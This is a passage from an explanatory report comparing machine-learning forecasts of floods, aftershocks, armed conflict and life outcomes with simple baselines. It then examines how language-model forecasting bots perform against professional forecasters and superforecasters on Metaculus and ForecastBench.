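The margin is less clear for rarer floods. For ten-year floods, the network scored better at 49% of gauges, worse at 24%, and roughly the same at the rest. Many ties are expected, because the average gauge has about 27 years of records, enough for only two or three ten-year floods. Both systems still miss many floods. For five-year floods, the network's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific.

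More data has improved the forecasts since then. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* describes a network trained on nearly 16,000 gauges that is as accurate seven days ahead as its predecessor was at five. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Google's operational system in 1,223 river basins. They measured skill by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which uses the river's average flow as the baseline. In basins with gauges, the new system's six-day forecasts were as good as the old system's same-day forecasts. In basins without gauges, the gain was only one day. A network can therefore forecast a river without records of its flow, but it does much better when it has those records.

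A reviewer of that paper, in comments published by EGUsphere (2026), objected that scores for daily flow can't show that a flood-warning system works, since small and medium-sized basins usually need hourly forecasts. This is a fair limit on what Google has shown, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two versions.

Other groups have had similar success with different networks. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 3,616 gauges. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.59, against 0.56 for the first version of Google's model, a difference within the margin of error. It had the best F1 score for floods that happen every year or two, but GloFAS had the best score for 20-year floods. This is weak evidence that physics-based models predict extreme floods better, because the test contained only 92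 flood days that severe, compared with 6,718 at the lowest threshold. The GloFAS figures also came from a reconstruction of past river flow rather than real forecasts.

The method suits rivers because rain causes most floods, and the network gets rainfall as an input. Forecasting a river a few days ahead mostly means working out how the land will respond to rain that has already fallen or is forecast. Land responds to rain in broadly similar ways everywhere, so records from one river help with forecasting another. Better weather forecasts also directly improve flood forecasts, and Google's current system uses forecasts from GraphCast.

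Flash floods are harder to forecast because they often strike places with no gauge to measure them. Engadget's *Google built a flash-flood prediction tool using Gemini and old news reports* (2026) describes how Google used its Gemini language model to turn more than 5 million news reports into a record of 2.6 million floods for training a separate forecasting model. The same method could help with social subjects, where much of the past exists only as text, although the record would still miss places that journalists ignore.

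### Aftershocks

Neural networks have been less successful with earthquakes. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would occur from the change in stress that a large earthquake causes in the surrounding rock. It was more accurate than the classical rule based on stress, but that rule was a weak baseline. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network using only two adjustable parameters in a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) describes the episode as tempering the apparent gain from deep learning.

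The baseline that seismologists take seriously is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. In this model, earthquakes spread somewhat like infections, and each one temporarily raises the chance of others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ k(mⱼ) g(t − tⱼ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The triggering power of an earthquake of magnitude mⱼ is k(mⱼ), which grows exponentially with magnitude, and g describes how the effect fades with time. If each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the number of aftershocks by ten, a magnitude 7 earthquake triggers as many aftershocks as a hundred magnitude 5 earthquakes combined.

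Fuller versions of ETAS also predict where aftershocks will happen. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compares one of these versions with five neural models on records of Californian earthquakes between 1971 and 2021. This version has nine adjustable numbers, while GraphCast has 36.7 million. None of the five neural models outperformed it overall. Some came close or did marginally better at predicting timing, but ETAS predicted location better than every network that was scored on it.

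Stockman and colleagues also had ETAS and two of the networks simulate each coming day 10,000 times. A forecast passed if the actual number of earthquakes fell within the simulations' plausible range. For all of California, ETAS passed on 95.8% of days and the two networks on 86.2% and 86.7%. On a separate catalogue for southern California, ETAS passed on 92.6% of days and the networks on 69.6% and 27.4%.

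The networks did worst compared with ETAS during large earthquake sequences, when people most need a forecast. Stockman and colleagues give several reasons. None of the networks took account of magnitude, although a large earthquake triggers far more aftershocks than a small one. The networks also used a shortened history, in some cases only the last 20 earthquakes, while ETAS adds up the effects of every earthquake in the record.

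A shortage of earthquakes can't be the whole explanation, because the largest dataset had 128,265 of them for training. But each catalogue entry gives little more than a time, a place and a magnitude, so the whole training set comes to about half a million numbers. That is less than a tenth of the numbers in a single snapshot of the atmosphere in the small version of GraphCast. Many of the numbers in a snapshot add little information, because neighbouring points have similar weather, but the gap is still very large.

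Some earlier reports of success with neural networks relied on a flawed test. A widely used benchmark for Japan left out November 2010 to December 2011 because the earthquake sequences in that period were "too long" and "outliers". It included the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn from aftershocks in the weeks after the period it was supposed to forecast. Stockman and colleagues found that this leakage inflated the scores.

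By 2026, neural networks had caught up with ETAS on several tests, partly by incorporating parts of it. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a network the ETAS estimates as extra inputs. On five Californian catalogues, it forecast the timing of earthquakes better than both ETAS and a purely neural model, provided the history included small earthquakes. It did not forecast magnitudes consistently better.

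Zhu instead borrowed from weather forecasting to build QuakeGen, a diffusion model that generates maps of how many aftershocks will occur in each place and how large the biggest will be. Zhu trained it on 2,046 aftershock sequences and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. It predicted where aftershocks would occur more accurately than the US Geological Survey's operational forecast at every horizon from three hours to 30 days. The survey's model spreads aftershocks in a circle, whereas real ones tend to line up along the fault. After the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan, for example, they stretched about 150 km from north-east to south-west, and QuakeGen reproduced that shape.

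The survey's model is easier to beat than ETAS because it starts from generic settings for each type of region. When Zhu compared QuakeGen with versions of ETAS tuned to two parts of southern California, QuakeGen scored better on both timing and location, though Zhu cautiously describes the result as matching ETAS. QuakeGen predicted too few aftershocks for the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake, the largest in the test period. The training record contains very few earthquakes of that size.

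Machine learning improved flood forecasts more than earthquake forecasts, for two likely reasons. First, forecasters can observe what causes a flood, but they have to infer the stress on a fault deep underground. Physics-based models that use estimates of this stress have seldom beaten ETAS in tests of forecasts made in advance, according to Zhu. Second, earthquake forecasts were already stronger. ETAS captures much of the pattern in earthquake catalogues, so there is less for a network trained on the same catalogues to add, while GloFAS was weaker on rivers it had not been tuned to. Wars resemble earthquakes in both respects, since many of their causes are hidden and a very simple forecast is hard to beat.

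### Armed conflict

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts how many people will die each month in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program supplies the death counts. VIEWS makes forecasts for whole countries and for squares about 55 km wide covering Africa and the Middle East. Its main developers work at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's data and the contests it runs for other forecasters.

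At each scale, forecasters can train on about 100 inputs for every month from 1990 to 2017, such as past violence, political institutions and economic conditions. With roughly 190 countries, that makes about 64,000 country-months, but 87% of them have no deaths. The remaining 8,000 or so are far from independent, because a ten-year war accounts for 120 of them. For the smaller squares, 99% of the values are zero.

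The horizon is also long compared with weather forecasting. In the 2023/24 challenge, thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to predict each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Like ensemble weather forecasters, they could submit up to 1,000 possible values for each place and month instead of one number.

An earlier VIEWS contest asked for forecasts of the change in deaths. Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change everywhere, a much worse result than the neural earthquake models had against ETAS. Hegre and colleagues still found that the best individual models were complex ones trained on a lot of data, so machine learning was of some use.

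Predicting no change is a strong baseline because peace and war both usually continue. Suppose 13 of 100 countries are at war, and the next month 12 of those wars continue, one ends, and a new one breaks out in a peaceful country. A forecast of no change is right about 98 countries, but it misses the new war, the event a government or aid agency would most want to know about in advance.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Once fighting has started, its recent intensity is a good predictor of next month's. Before it starts, the monthly death count is zero both in countries that will stay peaceful and in those that won't. The machine-learning models in the earlier VIEWS contest tended to miss these outbreaks. A model can therefore score well overall by tracking existing wars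 but still give no warning of new ones.

The 2023/24 challenge asked for a range of possible values partly for this reason. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a war next month that would kill 120 people. The expected number of deaths is 1.2, the same as in a country where one or two people die in clashes every month. Forecasting 1.2 deaths for both would hide the difference, so the forecast for the peaceful country needs to show a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120.

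Scoring the whole range with CRPS is of limited help. In the peaceful country, a forecaster who always answers zero has an expected CRPS of 1.2 deaths, and one who knows the exact risk has an expected CRPS of 1.188, which is only 1% better. Comparing average scores can therefore hardly show whether a system provides early warning. Scoring forecasts for countries at peace separately would be more informative.

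Some entries in the challenge were little more than baselines. One, by Drauz and Becker, uses each country's recent monthly death counts as the range of possible values for the coming months. This method is easy to understand but can't predict a change in trend. Another entry was a transformer that takes in many data series at once. Transformers have remained popular for this task, and *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) applies the same basic mechanism to conflict deaths.

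VIEWS continues to publish forecasts, including for 2026. Hegre et al. (2021) evaluated its early years and found that its overall performance was in line with what they had expected. That is some evidence that the system is reliable in use, but it doesn't show that VIEWS outperforms a simple baseline. Such forecasts can still help aid agencies decide where to send supplies, because agencies working in existing war zones need to know which wars will get worse.

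Researchers have begun to test language models on the same kind of question. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the model is given 60 days of evidence about a conflict and predicts whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of their recent level. The test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and violence escalated in 21% of them. Always predicting a 21% chance of escalation would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so a model needs a lower score than that to show skill.

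All five countries already had armed conflict, so the design tests predictions of escalation but not the harder task of predicting where conflict will start. The language model is also given the predictions of two conventional machine-learning models, so it could score well by repeating them. A fair comparison would need to show how much it adds to those predictions.

### Leakage in civil war prediction

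When errors in published comparisons were corrected, complex machine learning models did not predict civil war substantively better than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. Several papers in the late 2010s had reported that the complex models were far better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched this literature systematically, checked the text and code of 12 papers for errors, and traced the apparent gains to several forms of leakage.

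Leakage of this kind can be hard to notice. Suppose a dataset on civil war lacks income figures for many countries, especially those at war, because war disrupts data collection. Researchers often fill such gaps with software that estimates each missing value from the other columns. If they run it on the whole dataset before splitting off the test years, and one of the columns records whether there was a war, the estimated incomes will contain information about the outcome. A flexible model can then detect wars in the test data from the filled-in values. Logistic regression is less able to use such subtle patterns, so the error can make the flexible model look better than it is relative to logistic regression.

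Rare events make these mistakes harder to spot. Kapoor and Narayanan found that all the models had wide margins of error on new data, because a test set contains few outbreaks of civil war. If a test has 20 outbreaks, catching three more raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points, whether the cause is skill, luck or leakage.

The Japanese earthquake benchmark shows that leakage also affects forecasting in physical domains. But a false claim of skill in weather forecasting would become obvious within weeks, because weather models issue new forecasts every day. Exposing the same error in a model of civil war outbreaks might take years of live forecasts, which makes the VIEWS practice of collecting forecasts before the events especially valuable.

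### Individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested the method on individual people. In 2017, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave researchers data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth around 2000. The data covered the years up to the child's ninth birthday, with thousands of variables per family. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had trouble affording basics. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports 160 submissions, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning.

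The organisers measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions explain. R² is the skill score with the average outcome as the baseline. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. No score for the other four outcomes exceeded 0.06. Because R² uses squared errors, even a score of 0.23 means the typical error was only about 12% smaller than the baseline's.

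Hundreds of researchers had thousands of variables to work with, but their best submissions only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

One objection is that six outcomes are too few, and that others might be far more predictable. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), including Salganik, tested 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using more than 15,000 variables on 2,121 families, and held out the other half of the families for a final check.

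If researchers choose the best of 15,160 models by its score on some families and then report that score, they overstate the model's accuracy, because part of the score is luck. Cantrell and colleagues therefore chose the best model using one set of families and measured its accuracy on another.

The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The researchers also compared each winner with a regression on one automatically chosen variable. The median gain in R² over the regression was 0.01, and the regression did better in 31% of cases. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35, but the gain over the regression was only 0.06.

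The few large gains had simple explanations. The winning model for the child's height at 15 had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression on the child's sex alone. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, the regression also reached 0.62. The complex model's advantage apparently came almost entirely from the link between height at nine and height at 15.

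R² has the same form as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, so the river and life-outcome models can be roughly compared. The median is nearly 0.6 for the river models and 0.03 for the life-outcome models. The comparison favors rivers, because their flow follows the seasons and a baseline of average flow ignores that. The river forecasts are also for only a few days ahead, while the life-outcome forecasts are for six years ahead. Even so, the gap is very wide, and a machine-learning model that uses the histories of thousands of families does about as well as a prediction based on one well-chosen fact.

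Life outcomes are hard to predict partly because the survey can't record everything that will affect them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why prediction was difficult. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For example, a child's grades at 15 may depend on a divorce, an illness or a good teacher after the last survey, and the model has no data on those events.

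The other part is limited data. With 15,000 variables and about 2,000 families, a model can find many patterns that hold only by chance, so much larger datasets might improve predictions. The best-known attempt to use one is life2vec, a transformer that Savcisens and colleagues published in 2024. It processes the events in a person's Danish government records, such as jobs and diagnoses, much as a language model processes words, and predicts outcomes such as early death.

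Predicting early death well would not overturn the results from the American families, because death is closely tied to age and illness, which government records contain, and some outcomes are much easier to predict than others even within one dataset. Cantrell and colleagues count life2vec among newer methods, most of which are not yet standardised enough to test on hundreds of outcomes. They expect larger samples to improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. It is therefore not yet known how accurate such models can become. The important test is how much they improve on predictions from a few well-chosen variables across many outcomes.

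The content of the data may matter more than its size. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that compared a small survey with a large government register for predicting who would have or adopt a child. The survey did better, largely because it had asked people whether they intended to have children. Intentions helped to predict births much as rainfall helps to predict floods, because both are direct causes. Data on intentions are harder to get for wars, because a government planning an attack has good reason to hide its plans.

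## How language models forecast, and how they compare with the best humans

Language-model forecasters rely on what a language model has learned from text and on news they look up for each question. They don't need a table of past cases like those used to forecast river levels and war deaths. For years they forecast much less well than skilled people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that the best models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

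### One forecast, step by step

Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast public events and are scored on accuracy, runs regular tournaments for these systems, which it calls bots. It also enters simple bots of its own, all with the same instructions, or prompt, to compare their language models. The prompt, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reproduces, is about 30 lines long and has changed little since 2024.

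One question in the spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file the registration papers for a stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March. The model gets the question with some background, the criteria that decide between yes and no, and the fine print. American companies can send the regulator a confidential draft before they file publicly, so the right probability might depend on whether a draft counts under the rules. When Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, one theme was that unusual cases and misread criteria cause catastrophic misses.

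The model's training stopped at some past date, so a program searches for recent news and adds a summary to the prompt, presented as a research assistant's work. The choice of search service seems to matter little. Eleven of Metaculus's spring bots used the same language model with different search arrangements, and the best two averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. Winning bots did use more distinct research sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the rest, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*. Skilled bot makers may simply do more of everything, so this doesn't prove that a second source helps.

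Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It then explains its reasoning and gives a probability. The instructions for the reasoning step include a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

The first two items amount to a rough base rate. Suppose a company like OpenAI has a 2% chance of filing in any given week. The chance that it files within nine weeks is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, and the chance that it files within three weeks is about 6%. A forecaster who ignores the deadline would give the same answer in both cases. Leaning towards the status quo is also correct on average, because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no.

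News then moves the estimate. If reports that the company has hired banks are three times as likely when a filing is coming as when it isn't, the odds triple and 17% becomes about 37%. A language model doesn't usually do this arithmetic explicitly, but some bot makers separate the two stages. The bot that won Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 wrote one report on the outside view (how often such things happen) and another on the inside view (what is particular about this case), then made five final predictions. The two scenarios in Metaculus's prompt have a similar purpose, since a model that has just read ten articles about a coming listing has plenty of material for a yes, and the prompt makes it also describe how the answer could be no.

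Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so Metaculus runs the prompt five times and combines the results. How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. If one run has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of n runs has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five runs reduces the error by only 8% if the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 28% if the correlation is 0.4. Runs of one model on the same news summary share most of their mistakes, which is why many bot makers mix models from different companies. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament took the median of several models' forecasts and included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others.

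The last step is to correct for over- or underconfidence. A developer who finds that events the bot calls 70% likely happen 78% of the time can stretch later forecasts accordingly. One common formula is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and with a = 0.7 it becomes 64%. Bot makers disagree about whether to push forecasts away from 50%. The usual argument for doing so is that each forecaster in a group has some information the others lack, so their median is too cautious. This argument applies better to ten people who have read different things than to five runs of one model.

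Most winners also cap their forecasts at some minimum and maximum, and the scoring rule shows why. Metaculus compares two forecasters, A and B, with a head-to-head score, which for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

Like the Brier score, this score rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. If a bot gives an event 1% and its human opponents give it 10%, the bot gains about 10 points when the event doesn't happen and loses 230 when it does. It needs 24 successes to make up for one miss. Capping the forecast at 3% would limit the loss to 120 points and reduce the gain from each success by about two points.

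### How much the scaffolding adds

The most successful bots do much more than this. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), calls the usual design a "scaffold", a program that leads an ordinary language model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, runs several kinds of research at once. Part of it opens the web pages that will settle the question and reads screenshots of them.

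Until mid-2025 this scaffolding helped surprisingly little. Metaculus's one-prompt bots came fourth, sixth, first and second in the first four tournaments. In autumn 2025 the best of them came 14th out of 134, and in spring 2026 18th out of 173. The bots above it had better scaffolds and mostly newer models, so we can't tell from the ranks alone how much each helped. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but can't bring a weak model up to the level of the best. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that specialised systems are about six months ahead of general ones like ChatGPT and Claude.

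Letting the model reason for longer helps too. Metaculus entered eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version did better in all eight comparisons. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries, but they aren't fully independent because all the pairs answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

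Much of the other advice about building bots has weaker support. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) reports a survey of 48 bot makers who competed in the spring tournament. Using the newest model, GPT-5.4, for the final prediction had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42. But none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

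### Why past questions flatter a model

Bot developers usually backtest changes, which means trying them on questions that have already resolved. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) observed in May that most claims of AI matching the best humans came from backtests, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results on large sets of live questions.

Leakage is one reason for distrust, because even a small amount can noticeably raise a bot's score. Suppose that for one question in twenty, the bot's search finds a page written after the event, and the bot gives the right answer a probability of 99% instead of 60%. It gains 50 points on each of those questions, which raises its average over the whole test by 2.5 points. That is more than the gap between the best bots and the best humans in 2026.

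A test without leakage can still mislead if developers use it many times. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a prompt that are all equally good, and luck typically moves a version's average score by two points. The best-scoring version will look four or five points better than it is. As with the life-outcome models, the remedy is to test that version on new cases.

Past questions also come from one stretch of history. If little happened in those months, the version that most favors the status quo will score best on the test and then do badly in a more eventful period. Adding more questions from the same months doesn't fix this, because a single war or market crash can determine the answers to dozens of them.

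Live tournaments avoid leakage, but each one covers only a few hundred questions, so their results come with wide margins of error.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus has compared bots with people in six live tournaments. The people are a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions between January and April. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, which were chosen mostly at random.

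Metaculus picked the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and taking the top ten. The top ten on the questions both groups answered would have included some bots that were merely lucky there. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions and the average for forecasts of a quantity.

The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. A program needs little time, so the short window probably hurt the bots less than it would have hurt people.

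The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each tournament. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column makes each score easier to interpret. It assumes the professionals gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, and shows the probability the bots would have given it to get that score.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability where professionals gave 60% |
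|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 60% |

The tournaments before and after the jump had about the same number of shared questions. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, report 100 for the first quarter of 2025, out of 424 that bots forecast, and the second quarter had 93. The summer figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table follows from that p-value.

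In the four tournaments of 2024 and 2025, the bots showed no clear improvement, and the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was far too large to be luck. Most of the gap then disappeared, but there are no head-to-head scores between mid-2025 and January 2026, so we can't tell whether this happened gradually or all at once.

The professionals may still be slightly better than the bots, even though the two are statistically level. The spring interval allows for a human lead of nearly five points, which is like giving the actual outcome a 60% chance when the bots give it 57%. Pooling the spring and summer results gives a human lead of about one point, with a margin of error of about three. These results rule out a lead like that of 2025.

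In spring the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, yet the average scores were almost even. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. But an overconfident team can win most questions and still have the worse average. If a set of events each have an 8% chance, and the bots say 8% while the professionals say 3%, the professionals win 92% of the time by about 5 points each and lose the rest by about 98 points each, so they end up about 3 points per question behind. The spring result fits the professionals usually being a little bolder and sometimes losing points for it, though it could have other explanations.

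Results by type of question were uneven:

| Type of question | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 | Shared questions, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Quantity | −23.2 | +3.47 | 27 |

The bots were ahead on quantities, such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April 2026. Metaculus warns against giving much weight to samples this small, and there are two more reasons for caution. Its system rejects forecasts of a quantity that fall almost entirely outside the allowed range, so the bots' worst forecasts don't lower their scores. Some bot makers had also found a way to raise their scores without forecasting any better. Airbus can only deliver a whole number of aircraft in a month, for example, so a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none in between. People can't easily do the same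 because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. On the shared spring questions, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and only two bots beat the tenth. By summer, four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

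Nine professionals individually beat every bot, but their team only tied with the bot team, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. The professionals could read one another's forecasts, so by the end they probably shared many of their errors, while bots from ten different makers made more varied ones. The best spring bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, however. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

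### The Metaculus Cup

The professionals in these tournaments are a small, selected group. The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, is open to anyone, and people and bots compete on the same leaderboard. In the spring 2026 cup, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who published those standings, works with Preseen, but the scores come from Metaculus.

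AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup, which ended in September, and the news agency AFP reported in October that no AI had won before. This is good evidence that the best bots now rank among the best human entrants, but weaker evidence that they are better than the best people in general. First place among many strong entrants in a single season depends partly on luck. Points also add up over questions, so a bot that answers every one has an advantage over a person who is sometimes busy.

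### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The other main comparison is with superforecasters, people chosen for their record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this comparison on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question.

Dataset questions come from fixed templates applied to series of numbers, such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia data and records of armed conflict, so a program can produce them by the thousand. A typical one might be whether a country's unemployment rate will be higher in a month than it is now. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern single events.

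In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, filters the results for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

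The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't all support it equally well. Two equally accurate forecasters would often produce a gap like Cassi's. A p-value of 0.14 is about what one would expect from a slightly worse system tested on too few questions to show the difference.

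AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a preliminary leaderboard that counts only these questions ranked 17 systems above them. The institute called this a significant development because, until very recently, only one system, from Google DeepMind, had ranked above them. It thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Systems can see the market price when they answer these questions, so the market may account for much of a high rank.

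The institute cautions that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. Its most serious caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so no superforecaster has answered the questions that the 2026 systems answered. The comparison therefore relies on statistical extrapolation, which the institute says grows less reliable with time.

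In simplified form, the extrapolation compares superforecasters and AI systems through a shared reference forecaster. If superforecasters had a Brier score 0.03 better than the reference on the 2024 questions, and a new AI system scores 0.03 better than it on the 2026 questions, the two are treated as equally skilled. This works only if the reference is as good, compared with people, in 2026 as it was in 2024. If the reference is a language model whose knowledge has gone out of date, it will do worse on the new questions, and the AI will look better than it is.

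The published scores can also confuse readers who compare them over time. *The Copier Line* (2026) points out that the superforecasters' score, adjusted for question difficulty, has stayed at −0.0173 since July 2024 because they have made no new forecasts. Their published index nevertheless fell by 4.7 points in four months, because the institute converts scores to the index using a reference value that had risen. The change doesn't affect rankings on a given day, but a graph that mixed index values from different dates would falsely show human skill falling.

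### The dispute over the human baseline

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. It has a commercial interest in the answer, although it says the best forecasts come from superforecasters and AI together. Good Judgment had already complained earlier in the year, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), that the institute had made superforecasters sound more confident than they were that AI would soon beat their benchmark.

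Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replies to the parity announcement. One objection is that the human forecasts are old, which the institute concedes. Another is that the superforecasters in 2024 worked alone and couldn't update their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The baseline may therefore understate what superforecasters can do.

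The Metaculus results partly answer this. Professionals and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time, and although the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, the result was close to a tie. Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, but both groups were chosen for long records of accuracy, so a large difference between them would be surprising. Each question closed after three days, so the tournaments don't test updating over months. A team that follows a crisis closely for half a year might still beat a bot, but a bot can run again every hour, so it isn't clear which would gain more from revising.

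The institute planned a new round with superforecasters and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment objects that the new baseline will go out of date too, which is a good reason to repeat the exercise regularly, as Metaculus does, rather than to abandon it. A new round would also measure something slightly different, because superforecasters in 2026 can consult far better AI systems than they could in 2024.

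Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the line between dataset and market questions is blurred. It points to two of the institute's examples of market questions, whether Lionel Messi will score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The company says these are really dataset questions because sports databases and climate records can settle them.

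This confuses how people settle a question with how they forecast it. Official results settle an election, but that doesn't make the election easy to predict. The climate example is the better of the two, because people can forecast the next temperature mostly from a long series of past ones. For Messi and Ronaldo, past goals help, but so do the players' fitness and the strength of their opponents, and people usually call combining such information judgment.

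The company makes a stronger point when it says that its clients bring it other kinds of problem, such as new geopolitical situations and risks with little past data. Tournament questions need clear rules and an answer within weeks or months, but a government deciding on sanctions may want to know about effects that take years and are hard to define. Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus shows that bots do well on questions like that. But superforecasters also earned their reputation in tournaments, so their record is little evidence that they do well on them either.

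## How much language models add to market prices and expert opinion

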